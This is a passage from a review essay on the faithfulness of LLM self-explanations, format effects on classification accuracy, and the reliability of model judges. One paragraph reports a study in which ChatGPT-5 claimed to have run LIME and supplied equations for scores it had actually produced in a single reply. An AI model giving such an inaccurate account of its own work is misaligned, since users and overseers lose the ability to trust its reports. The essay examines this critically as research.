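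Part of this gap comes from how the comparison is set up. The outside methods rerun the model on altered records and look for changes in the answer, and the researchers score the results in nearly the same way. One of these methods, CERTA, copies values from other records until the answer flips, so its perfect score for edits is unsurprising. The model writing its own explanation gets one attempt and cannot check it. The results still matter to users, who can choose between the two kinds of explanation, but the outside methods need many more calls to the model.

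In Brandl and Eberle's experiment, by contrast, the models' self-explanations did better than the outside methods on the first few words removed. Those methods used the models' gradients and often gave the most weight to formatting, such as the marker that opens a text. Outside methods vary widely, and a self-explanation can be better than one and worse than another.

Teofili and colleagues also found that the explanations changed with the prompt. Field rankings from different prompts often had a correlation between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and LLaMA, and about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. Rankings by field and by word often had almost nothing in common, even when the researchers averaged the word scores within each field. If the decision was the same each time, these explanations can't all be correct. But the outside methods also agreed only modestly across fields and words, so averaging the word scores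 may cause some of the mismatch.

If a model gives "white petals" in a feature list but emphasises the flower's centre in free text, either one of the explanations is unfaithful or incomplete, or the requested format changed how the model decided.

The researchers then asked each model how it had arrived at its scores, and collected 20 replies from each. ChatGPT-5 most often said that it had run LIME, a technique that fits a simple formula to the model's answers on many altered copies of an input, and it supplied the equations. But it had produced the scores in a single reply without running LIME, and in some descriptions it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb that compared the fields and said it had not run LIME. LLaMA gave different accounts for different records. A model's technical description of a method is therefore no evidence that it used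 the method.

Comparing a model's explanation with one from an outside method can also mislead, because the two answer different questions. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on predicting whether borrowers would repay their loans, from 21 named features such as income and interest rate. It estimated each feature's influence with SHAP, which measures how predictions change when different combinations of features are replaced with typical values. The models' statements about which features helped or hurt an application often disagreed with these estimates.

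But the prompt for those statements gave only the name of a feature and no applicant's data. A statement that high income generally favours an applicant may be correct even if income made little difference to one particular prediction. The disagreement shows that a model's general statements about features are a poor guide to its behaviour, but it provides little evidence about explanations of individual decisions. The researchers estimate that the SHAP calculation took about 440 model calls per loan, whereas the model produces a self-explanation along with its answer.

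### Explanations that look more human

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, examined whether more human-like explanations are also more faithful. They gave film reviews and pairs of sentences to ten models from the LLaMA 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with about 1 to 72 billion weights. Each model labelled the input, edited it as little as possible to reverse the label, and labelled the edited version. The researchers measured faithfulness as the share of edits that reversed the label, and also measured the share of changes that fell on words human annotators had marked as evidence.

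The edit was requested in three ways. The baseline prompt contained the original label and a request for a minimal edit. A chat-history version kept the original classification in the same conversation. A rationale-guided version had the model first list the words responsible for the label, then change only some of them.

The rationale-guided edits matched the human evidence best in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and they also stayed closest to the original text in 15. The researchers conclude that the rationale-guided prompt made explanations look better to people but less faithful.

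Their figures support only part of that conclusion. The rationale-guided edits reversed the label more often than the baseline edits in 11 of the 20 combinations, and the averages were almost equal, at 63% and 62%. The chat-history version averaged 65%. The three largest Qwen models showed the clearest loss, with the rationale-guided prompt doing worse than the baseline on both datasets and averaging 84% against 90%. So listing the evidence first made the edits more human-like but not reliably more faithful, and in some strong models it made them less faithful.

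Model size mattered much more than the prompt. On film reviews, the smallest LLaMA model reversed its own label in 4% of cases on average, and the largest did so in 89%. Across all settings, each doubling in size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points.

Larger models may understand their own decisions better, as the researchers suggest, or they may just write better reviews. To turn "the film was dull" into "the film was gripping", a model must be able to write a positive review and recognise one when it labels the result, but it doesn't have to be able to identify which word determined its original answer.

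Siegel and colleagues, who also found that larger models did better, raise the possibility that some explanations are faithful only by coincidence. If a problem has one natural solution, a capable model will probably use it, and a human-sounding explanation will describe it correctly. For an ordinary daisy, for example, petals are both the obvious reason to give and a good way to recognise the flower. An explanation that cites petals would be unfaithful for Model B, which relies on the lawn, but tests on ordinary examples would rarely reveal this.

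### An objection to tests that alter the input

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests of this kind do not suit self-explanations. A language model can give different answers to the same input, and a trivial change, such as a missing comma, may also alter its answer. A new label therefore need not mean that the removed word was important. The model can also answer from prior knowledge, and some models still predict a sentiment after researchers have removed every word that expresses one. Altered text may also look so unnatural that the model refuses to answer or behaves unusually in some other way.

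These are good reasons to distrust a single altered input, but researchers can control for several of them. Teofili and colleagues repeated their experiments five times, and every measure varied by less than 5%. To separate the effect of a feature from the effect of altering the input at all, researchers can remove something else of the same size. For the daisy, they could paint over an equal area of lawn. If painting over the lawn changes the label as often as painting over the petals, the petals have no special role. Siegel and colleagues similarly compare how often explanations mention words that changed the answer and words that did not. If a trivial word like "greyish" changes the answer, it is a real cause, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

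A model's reliance on prior knowledge can even make a test informative. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that if removing the features cited in an explanation leaves the model's answer unchanged, this can count as evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. For example, a few-shot explanation may describe a comparison with the labelled photographs. If the model's answers never change when researchers swap those photographs for others, that description is doubtful.

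Redundant features and damage to the input still make explanations difficult to test. An explanation that fails a well-controlled test is probably wrong or incomplete, but passing shows only that it is consistent with the model's behavior under the particular changes the researchers tried.

Because of this objection, Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend paying more attention to whether explanations help people make decisions. But they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs a way to test faithfulness.

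### Predicting the model's next answer

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to other inputs. It is easier to compare across formats than the results of a removal test, and it can be measured on natural inputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used it to compare several kinds of explanation for question answering.

The study used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Both questions in a pair are about the same passage, and some questions can't be answered from it. Three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, answered both questions and explained their answer to the first. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. The gain in simulatability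 is how much the explanation raises the percentage of predictions that exactly match the model's answer.

Some explanations came from MExGen, a method that altered the passage to find the sentence or word that most influenced the model's answer. The researchers inserted the result into a fixed phrase such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", or had GPT-4o-mini rewrite it as a fluent sentence. The models that gave the answers wrote the remaining explanations themselves, either as a justification after the answer or as step-by-step reasoning before it.

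| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Influential sentence with its key word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Fluent rewrite | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

*Gain in exact matches, in percentage points.*

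The single words were almost useless. In one example, the explanation for the answer "Arthur Woolf" was only "Arthur", which gives an observer no information about the next question. The fluent rewrites gained only about 2 points, compared with about 20 for the step-by-step reasoning. Length can't explain the difference, because the rewrites averaged about 31 words, roughly as long as the reasoning.

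For Llama, the reasoning corrected 332 predictions and made 43 correct ones wrong. In one corrected case, the second question was about when an "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. Without the explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would give a date. After seeing the model's reasoning that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

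This example also shows why a gain in simulatability is hard to interpret. The reasoning may help by revealing how the model thinks or what the passage says. Hong and Roth write that the predictor has the whole original input, but the prompts in their appendix contain the questions, the first answer and the explanation, without the passage. If they used those prompts, any explanation that quoted or summarised the passage gave GPT-5-mini facts it did not otherwise have.

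The researchers tested random sentences from the passage for comparison. For Llama, these gave an average gain of 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the influential sentence, so the choice of sentence mattered. But an influential sentence is likely to contain the answer to the first question, and many unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 closely resemble answerable ones. The same sentence may therefore help any model with the second question.

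Hong and Roth addressed this problem for step-by-step reasoning with a transfer test, in which they gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and had it predict another model's answers. If the reasoning helped only by showing how the first model reached its answers, it should be little help in predicting a different model's answers.

| Reasoning from | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
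|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | **+24.0** | +16.3 | +20.1 |
| Mistral | +19.0 | **+18.4** | +21.8 |
| Qwen | +22.8 | +17.4 | **+22.3** |

*Gain in exact matches, in percentage points. Bold marks a model's own reasoning.*

Each column compares sources of reasoning for the same target. A model's own reasoning was always the best, but by only 0.4 to 5.0 points. It added 21.5 points on average and another model's reasoning added 19.6, so about nine tenths of the benefit was available from a model that had not made the decision. Most of the gain seems to come from information about the task, with a small part specific to the model.

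The three models may also have reasoned in similar ways, so one model's explanation could accurately describe another's reasoning. The transfer test can't rule this out, but it does show that a large gain in simulatability is not enough to establish that an explanation describes the reasoning of the model that wrote it.

Other checks supported the result for reasoning better than the result for sentences. With DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, Llama's reasoning still gained 17.9 points, but the influential sentence gained only 3.9 instead of 16.9. Oddly, in the main results, adding the key word to the influential sentence nearly halved its gain for Llama, although the observer still had the whole sentence. Apparently, how the wording affects the predictor matters a good deal.

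The researchers also trained a small model to imitate the larger models' answers, with or without their explanations as extra training material. Adding step-by-step reasoning improved the imitation of Llama by 15.3 points and of Mistral by 3.3. Adding the influential sentences improved neither, so the two ways of measuring simulatability give consistent results for reasoning but not for sentences.

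These results don't rank the three formats for few-shot image classification. The experiment used questions about a written passage, where a sentence can contain the answer to the next question. A phrase like "white petals" doesn't help in that way when the next photograph shows a different flower. The influential sentences and words also came from an outside method, so they aren't equivalent to free text and feature lists written by the model. The most relevant comparison is between reasoning before an answer and justification after it, because the central experiment put explanations first. However, its free-text prompt was for a brief justification rather than worked steps.

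An equivalent experiment could be run with images. Observers would read a model's explanation in one of the three formats and predict the model's labels for new photographs, including some with unusual backgrounds. They would also read explanations from other models, as in the transfer test. Someone who read "white petals, yellow centre" from model B would wrongly expect it to recognise a daisy against a blue sky.

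## How the requested format changes the classification

In Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues' experiment, the models wrote the explanation before the label, so the explanation could affect the label. The formats therefore did not quite explain the same decision, which makes them harder to compare.

Suppose the daisy's petals look cream in warm evening light. A model that only has to give a label might still answer "oxeye daisy". If it first has to write a value for "petal colour", it might write "yellow", and "sunflower" then becomes the natural answer. The format could also help, for example by leading the model to describe the centre of the flower before it gives a label.

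Let x stand for the images and candidate labels, f for the instructions about format, e for an explanation and y for a label. The probability that the model gives label y is

P(y | x, f) = Σₑ P(e | x, f) · P(y | x, f, e)

where the sum covers every explanation the model might write. The format appears in both factors. It affects which explanation the model writes, and it can affect the label even when the explanation stays the same, because the instructions are still in the prompt. Clear cases should survive either influence, so any effect on accuracy should come mainly from close decisions.

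### Accuracy under each request

The table gives the percentage of correct labels. The last two columns are averages calculated from the results for each model.

| Request | Gemini | Gemma | Qwen | LLaMA | All four | Without Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 96.9 | 94.4 | 95.1 | 88.5 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| Free text | 97.2 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 | 93.9 |
| Feature list | 96.9 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 93.1 | 92.8 |
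| Feature-value pairs | 95.8 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 86.5 | 92.3 | 92.2 |
| Description Logic | 96.2 | 92.4 | 83.0 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 92.5 |

Average accuracy falls at every step from the bare label to the axioms. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that deciding and explaining together is harder than deciding alone, which is also the claim in their title.

Qwen accounts for most of the fall. Out of 1,152 queries, the four models together labelled 42 fewer correctly with axioms than with a label alone, and 35 of those 42 were Qwen's. Without Qwen, the decline is no longer steady, because free text did slightly better than a label alone and axioms did slightly better than feature-value pairs. No single model declined steadily either. Gemini and LLaMA did best with free text, and Gemma did equally well with a label alone and with feature-value pairs.

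Qwen did have trouble with the axioms, mostly in tasks with one example per class, which account for 26 of the 35 lost labels. The judge found the explanations for these tasks almost empty, so the text before the label could have given it little support.

The choice of images limited what the experiment could detect. Every model labelled every flower correctly in the first three conditions, so a quarter of the queries could not show any improvement from explaining. Textures left more room for improvement, and the axioms seem to have helped LLaMA classify them. Its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 83.3% in the detailed results, although the paper's discussion gives the second figure as 86.1%. A gain of five textures out of 72 is too small to establish much, but it fits poorly with a general rule that more formal formats reduce accuracy.

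### Which differences could be chance

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues report no paired test of accuracy between formats. They mention McNemar's test, which would suit their design. It uses only the queries whose result changed. If b queries were right only with the bare label and c were right only with an explanation, then

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

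The published totals give b − c but not b + c, the number of changed queries. That number is at most the total number of errors in the two conditions, and at least the sum of the absolute differences in correct labels within each combination of model, dataset and task size. Gemma, for example, labelled 272 queries correctly in each condition, with a label alone and with feature-value pairs, but it lost at least four in some tasks and gained at least four in others.

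| Compared with label only | Change in correct labels | Queries that changed between right and wrong | Size of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | −2 | 25 to 146 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Feature list | −8 | 29 to 152 | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Feature-value pairs | −17 | 42 to 161 | 1.3 to 2.6 |
| Description Logic | −42 | 67 to 186 | 3.1 to 5.1 |

These limits assume 288 independent queries per model and condition. The lower limits may be off by one because the paper's detailed and summary figures differ by one query.

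Whatever the exact counts, the test would find no reliable loss for free text or feature lists. For feature-value pairs, the result depends on those counts. The loss with axioms is too large to be chance, but without Qwen it shrinks to seven labels and z can't exceed about 1.3. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the title's, that one of four models became much less accurate when it had to write formal logic first.

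The same method shows that somewhere between 4% and 14% of the queries changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, between free text and feature-value pairs. Most of the quality scores therefore compare explanations of the same label, but some compare explanations of different labels, such as "daisy" and "sunflower". The format may not have caused all of these changes, since models accessed through a company's servers can answer differently on a second run even at temperature 0. Running one format twice would show how much of the variation comes from this.

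### Losses on mathematics and logic

Most research on this question concerns machine-readable formats, such as JSON, and tasks that need several steps of reasoning. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that models reasoned significantly worse under format restrictions. Such a loss could come from the format instruction, which may distract the model or change what it writes, or from constrained decoding, in which software blocks any next piece of text that would break the format.

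In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave ten models competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. To separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it, they only described the format in the prompt in some runs and also enforced it in others.

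All six open-weight models lost accuracy on average, by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points when the format was only in the prompt. The researchers applied McNemar's test to 72 combinations of open model, task and format, and found a significant effect in 39. Of these, 36 showed the effect with the prompt alone, and three showed it only under constrained decoding. The prompt's effect matters for image explanations because Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues also set out their formats in the prompt. One of the most affected models was Qwen3 8B, a text model from the same family as the Qwen model that did badly with axioms.

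Without constrained decoding, three of the four closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) did 1.2 to 2.5 points better in a structured format than in free form. The older GPT-5 nano did 5.2 points worse. So a structured format doesn't always lower performance, although four closed models from three companies are a small sample.

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested the rival explanation that format prompts do harm because they are long and demanding. The JSON prompt required fields for understanding the problem, known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. Fan wrote a prose prompt that asked for the same analysis without the JSON notation, and compared both with a one-line request to think step by step. The table gives accuracy on 100 hard competition problems, averaged over three runs.

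| Model | Short request | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The content of the request cost Haiku 8 points, and the notation cost it another 28. The flower experiment lacks this kind of control.

Lee and colleagues found that the same model, Haiku, lost no accuracy in JSON, even on competition mathematics. Its loss in Fan's test came mainly from a bulky template under a tight length limit. Fan allowed replies of 2,048 tokens (pieces of text), and 49% of Haiku's JSON replies ran out of room. With four times the limit, its accuracy rose from 52.5% to 84.0%. A light JSON template with a single field for reasoning gave 90.3%.

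GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence that notation can interfere with reasoning. None of its replies were cut off, and a larger limit on reply length raised its accuracy only from 34% to 36%. Fan proposes that producing valid structure competes with solving the problem, so a model loses accuracy when it has little capacity to spare. Sonnet's stable scores fit this explanation. However, a later rerun of Sonnet's detailed JSON condition gave 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the company's service because the other conditions stayed stable. If Fan is right, a result from such a service can change by 30 points without any change to the experiment.

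In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached a much milder conclusion, finding no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. They had GPT-4o answer eight reasoning tasks in plain text, JSON, XML and YAML, and kept the content constant by requiring a part for reasoning and a part for the answer in every reply. They also varied the role the prompt assigned to the model, and combined paired tests across these versions.

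The 48 scenarios are 24 pairs of task and format, each counted at two significance thresholds. At the usual 5% threshold, format had a significant effect in two pairs, and about one would reach that threshold by chance if format never mattered. The two effects went in opposite directions, with JSON lowering accuracy on tracking shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5% and YAML raising accuracy on joining the last letters of words from 94.0% to 97.7%.

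Format may have an effect even when the measured difference is not statistically significant. On questions about running computer systems, GPT-4o scored 33% with JSON and 25% with plain text, but this difference was counted as no effect because the test could not rule out chance. Yuan and colleagues found format effects more often in small models, in 7 of 24 cases.

These findings are more compatible than they look. Lee and colleagues found significant losses mainly in mathematics and logic, and Fan found almost no effect on easy arithmetic problems. Yuan and colleagues used a fairly strong model and a simple template with room for reasoning. Large losses seem to occur only when the task is difficult, the model is near the limit of its ability, and the template is complex or leaves no room for reasoning.

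### Why images may behave differently

In the mathematics studies, the model could reason freely in the baseline, and the format reduced or rearranged that reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of structured replies were shorter than the free-form reply to the same question. In the flower experiment, the baseline was a bare label and every format added text, so a loss there can't come from removing written reasoning.

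Leaving out the reasoning also affects the two kinds of task differently. When Fan had GPT-4o give only an answer in JSON, its accuracy on the hard problems fell to 17%, compared with 59% when the template had a field for reasoning. Naming a flower doesn't require step-by-step reasoning, and writing about the flower first may even make the classification worse.

Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, tested this on two of the same image collections. They asked five open models to name the flower or pet breed, and also the type of aircraft or car, either directly or after reasoning. The prompts included no candidate labels or examples. Every model's average over the four collections was lower when it reasoned before answering, by 2.1 to 5.9 points.

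Accuracy fell on flowers for all five models, by about 8 points on average, but rose on pets for all five, by about 7. Zhu and colleagues describe the loss as consistent across the datasets, but their own figures for pets contradict this. They also trained one small model to keep its reasoning within set lengths, and accuracy fell as the permitted length increased. That result favours a short feature list over a long set of rules. However, the lengths ranged only from at most 20 characters up to 60 to 80, so the result is weak evidence about explanations of several sentences.

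*Vision-Language Model Reasoning for Contextual Semantic Mapping in Intralogistics* (2026) reports a similar result for newer models. It compared direct JSON answers with reasoning followed by JSON, and all three models tested classified objects more accurately with direct answers.

A single sentence in the format instructions can affect accuracy more than the layout does. In *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026) gave MedGemma, Google's medical model, thousands of microscope images of nine classes of bowel tissue. In one prompt, they requested the three most likely classes with probabilities. In another, they requested probabilities for all nine and prohibited commentary, reasoning and a chosen answer. The second prompt lowered accuracy by 14.8 percentage points on one set of images and 13.4 on another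 set from a different medical centre.

The lower accuracy seems to have come from the prohibition rather than the longer list of numbers. When the researchers removed the prohibition but kept the nine probabilities, accuracy rose by about 19 points on both sets. Changing the number of classes without the prohibition made no detectable difference.

The feature-list prompt in the flower experiment contained a similar prohibition, yet it lowered accuracy by at most a point or so in any model. That prompt still required a label, however, while MedGemma was not allowed to choose one. The models and tasks also differ, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the prohibition caused the drop in MedGemma's performance. Researchers should therefore vary the sentences of a format prompt one at a time before they attribute a loss to "lists" or "structure".

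Format can also change answers that need no reasoning. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) tested 44 models on open questions such as "Name a tree", requesting the reply in a data format instead of prose. On average, the answers moved towards the most common choice. Only six models showed a reliable change when tested individually, all in that direction. Such questions have many acceptable answers, whereas a photograph of a daisy has one correct label, so this effect probably occurs in classification only when the model is undecided about an image.

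### Reasoning first and formatting later

If a model loses accuracy by reasoning and formatting at once, a user can let it answer freely, then use a second request to put the answer into the required format. Lee and colleagues tested this with two calls, the first of which did not mention the format. Compared with producing the structure directly, this method significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of open model, task and format and worsened it in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before its formatted reply raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average, but made 11 combinations significantly worse.

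Fan used a single prompt with a thinking phase followed by a formatting phase, and measured how much of the loss this recovered:

recovery = (delayed − simultaneous)/(free − simultaneous)

Haiku's accuracy was 89.0% in free form, 54.3% when it reasoned and formatted together, and 82.0% when it formatted afterwards, so formatting afterwards recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy. GPT-4o-mini recovered 87% of its loss. A high recovery percentage can still mean a small gain if the model lost only one point. The two-phase prompt also gives more guidance than the short request, which may explain some of the gain.

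Lawrence, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested a version for images in *You May Speak Freely*. They asked three open models an open-ended question about a picture, such as what species it showed. Each model then read its own answer, without the picture, and chose a label from the full list of classes. They compared this with a direct answer that the software forced to match one of the class names.

Average accuracy across seven datasets of birds, flowers, aircraft, cars and food rose by 17.0 points for Qwen2.5-VL, 8.5 for Llama 3.2 Vision and 6.9 for InternVL3. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on flowers rose from 51.3% to 78.0%. Part of the gain came from dropping the instruction to answer with only the name. Phrases meant to start step-by-step reasoning did not help consistently, so the benefit seems to come from letting the model answer in its own words, whether or not it reasons step by step.

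This method would probably improve accuracy much less in few-shot tasks with two to four options. Lawrence and colleagues' models had to find one name among a hundred or more, and forced matching works badly for that. Gemini and Gemma lost so little accuracy in any of the three main formats that the method could recover almost nothing. It would be most useful for a model like Qwen if a user needed the axioms.

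Separating the label from the explanation can also hold the decision constant when comparing formats. A researcher could obtain a bare label and then request free text, a feature list and feature-value pairs for that label, each in a new copy of the conversation. Any difference between the explanations would come from the format, and the label would keep its baseline accuracy. But the explanations would all be justifications after the fact, which in Hong and Roth's experiment helped an observer predict a model's next answers much less than reasoning written beforehand.

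Alternatively, the model could describe the images freely and choose a label, and three separate requests could then convert the description into the three formats. The model would still write its reasoning before the label. The converted explanations could contain only what was in the description, and if the model wrote "yellow petals" by mistake, the error would appear in all three formats.

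## How far model judges and human experts can be trusted to compare formats

One model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, produced all the scores used to compare free text, feature lists and feature-value pairs in the central experiment. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues checked its scores against those of three researchers, who scored a sample of the explanations by hand, and those of a second model, which scored most of them. These checks give evidence on whether the judge can distinguish good explanations from bad ones, but much less on whether it ranks the formats as a person would.

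### Three researchers and 192 explanations

The sample had three explanations from each combination of model, dataset and kind of explanation (including the axioms), or 192 out of 4,608. Wherever a model made mistakes, at least one of the three explanations accompanied a wrong label. Two of the three researchers scored each explanation with the judge's rubrics. They could open the labelled images, which the judge never received, and their screen showed whether the label was correct.

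| Quality | Correlation with human scores (ρ) | Average distance from human scores | How far the axioms fell below the other formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.74 | 0.67 | 1.31 |
| Comprehensibility | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Instruction Following | 0.73 | 0.56 | 1.38 |
| Discriminativeness | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Logical Coherence | 0.62 | 0.56 | 1.75 |
| Specificity | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
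| Conciseness | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.13 |
| Accuracy to the image | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Concept Counting | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.17 |

*The human score is the average of two raters. The last column is the lowest of the judge's averages for the three main formats minus its average for the axioms.*

The researchers treat a correlation of 0.60 as substantial agreement, and six of the nine qualities reach it. On those same six, the axioms scored far below the other formats. The correlations pool all four kinds of explanation, so shared low ratings for the axioms would raise them. If the judge and the raters both ranked the 48 sets of axioms last but agreed no better than chance about the other 144 explanations, the correlation would still be 3q(1 − q), where q is the axioms' share of the sample. Here q is one quarter, which gives 0.56.

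Some of the axioms scored well, so the real separation was less clean, and 0.56 is an upper limit on what the axioms alone could contribute. Their influence is clearest for comprehensibility. Free text, feature lists and feature-value pairs all averaged above 4.9, leaving almost no difference to rank, so most of the 0.73 must come from the axioms.

Of the six correlations, the one for discriminativeness (0.66) depends least on the axioms, so it is better evidence. But the choice of sample may also have raised it. At least 50 of the 192 explanations (26%) accompanied wrong labels, compared with about 8% in the whole experiment. Explanations of wrong labels tend to give poor evidence for choosing one label over another, and the raters could see which labels were wrong. A correlation for the three main formats without the axioms would be a better guide, but the paper does not give one.

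### The reply about the ceiling

Most explanations score near 5 on both conciseness and accuracy to the image, so there is little variation to rank. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues therefore argue that the low correlations for these two qualities do not show that the judge is unreliable.

They are right about the ceiling, and even a good judge would be likely to get a low ρ there. But this only explains why the test reveals so little. It doesn't show that the judge would pass a better one. A judge that gave every explanation a 5 might have come closer to the raters' scores. The real judge's scores for accuracy to the image averaged 4.61 over the four kinds of explanation. If the raters' scores had the same average, a constant 5 would differ from them by 0.39 on average, compared with 0.47 for the real judge. For conciseness, the two differences would be 0.08 and 0.20. These comparisons are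 rough because the human averages are unpublished and the sample contained extra wrong labels.

The weakness matters most for accuracy to the image, where free text scored 0.35 points below feature lists. That gap comes from the minority of explanations that lost marks, so its reliability depends on how well the judge finds the false claims that a careful person would find. Researchers could test this by planting errors in explanations known to be true, such as changing "white petals" to "yellow petals", and counting how often the judge detects them in each of the three formats.

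The researchers offer a different explanation for Concept Counting, that the raters themselves found it hard to count features consistently. That is plausible, but if people can't agree on the right score, their ratings can't confirm the judge's low scores for feature-value pairs either.

### Agreement to within a point

Because people use rating scales differently, the researchers also devised a more forgiving measure, which they call tolerance-weighted agreement. If d is the distance between the judge's score and a human score, the pair earns

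S(d) = 1 if d = 0, 0.75 if d = 1, and 0 if d > 1

and the measure is the average of S over all pairs. It came to 0.75 for free text, 0.82 for feature lists, 0.84 for feature-value pairs and 0.73 for the axioms. The researchers conclude that the judge is "functionally aligned with human consensus".

A judge that was always off by one point would score 0.75, the same as the real judge on free text. A judge that always answered 4 would also score 0.75 if the human scores were evenly split between 3 and 5. The measure doesn't correct for such cases. It also tends to be higher for qualities on which nearly everything scores the same. Conciseness reached 0.92 although its correlation was only 0.50, while discriminativeness had a higher correlation but reached only 0.64. A value of 0.64 is possible only if the judge and the humans differed by two or more points on at least 15% of the scores.

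A one-point tolerance is also very wide for comparing these formats, because the largest difference between any two of them on any quality was 0.41 points. The measure also ignores the direction of an error. If a judge gave a 3 to every free-text explanation that deserved a 4, and correctly gave every feature list a 4, agreement would be 0.75 for free text and 1 for lists. Both values seem high, but the judge would have rated lists a full point above free text when the two deserved equal scores.

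Checking the ranking of the formats would require the average human scores for each format, or at least the judge's average error in each direction, but the paper reports neither. The ranking therefore depends on the model judge, and the human validation supports it only indirectly.

### Why the human scores could not settle the ranking

Publishing the human averages would be of limited help, because the sample has only 48 explanations in each format. If human scores varied as much as the judge's, the difference between two formats would have a standard error of about 0.18 points for accuracy to the image and 0.28 for discriminativeness. The accuracy gap between free text and lists would then be about two standard errors. The lead of feature-value pairs on discriminativeness, 0.22 to 0.29 points, would be about one standard error, so the human scores could easily reverse it by chance.

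The three pairs of raters also did not get the same mixture of formats, because the explanations were in order of format when the researchers divided them into blocks. If the blocks were consecutive runs of 64, one pair scored all the free text and another all the axioms. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues mention that one rater gave higher scores than the other two on every quality. If that rater was one point more generous, the average for any pair that included them would rise by half a point, which is more than any gap between the three formats. Part of the difference in tolerance-weighted agreement between free text and feature-value pairs could have the same cause.

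The uneven blocks are also the researchers' reason for not reporting how well the raters agreed with one another. Without that figure, it is hard to say how good a correlation of 0.66 is. The judge is about as good as another person if two people's ratings correlate at 0.70, but clearly worse if they correlate at 0.90.

A better design would show each rater explanations in all three formats for the same images, in random order and without marking the labels as right or wrong. Comparing formats within the same rater and image would keep differences in rater generosity and image difficulty from affecting the result.

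### A second judge, with and without the labelled images

The second check used Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, a larger relative of one of the four classifiers. It scored the explanations once with only the query image, as the first judge had, and once with the labelled images as well. Comparing its two sets of scores isolates the effect of adding the labelled images, while comparing its first set with the original scores isolates the effect of changing the judge. All three sets of scores cover 3,504 explanations, about 1,000 in each of the main formats and 497 sets of axioms.

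| Quality | Second judge with and without the labelled images (ρ) | First and second judge, both without them (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Discriminativeness | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Specificity | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Completeness | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Concept Counting | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Logical Coherence | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy to the image | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Instruction Following | 0.34 | 0.25 |
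| Conciseness | 0.32 | 0.45 |

The labelled images changed the average discriminativeness score by only 0.05 points. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues infer that, as they had expected, the judge's own knowledge of the classes was enough to assess this quality. The stable average supports this inference, but the correlation of 0.63 is harder to interpret. It shows considerable reordering, and the second judge never repeated the task with nothing changed. If two identical runs also correlated at about 0.63, the images made no difference, but if they correlated at 0.90, the images affected the scores of individual explanations even though the average barely changed.

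The figures for conciseness suggest that the second judge's scores are very noisy. An explanation's wordiness does not depend on the labelled photographs, yet the second judge's conciseness scores agreed less with each other (0.32) than with a different model's (0.45).

With the labelled images in view, the second judge scored discriminativeness 0.42 points higher than the first. The researchers state that this difference was uniform across all four kinds of explanation. If so, it doesn't affect the comparison between formats, and feature-value pairs keep their lead. This is the best evidence that the lead does not depend on one judge, but the researchers give no figures by format, and a difference that varied by 0.2 or 0.3 points between formats would be enough to remove the lead.

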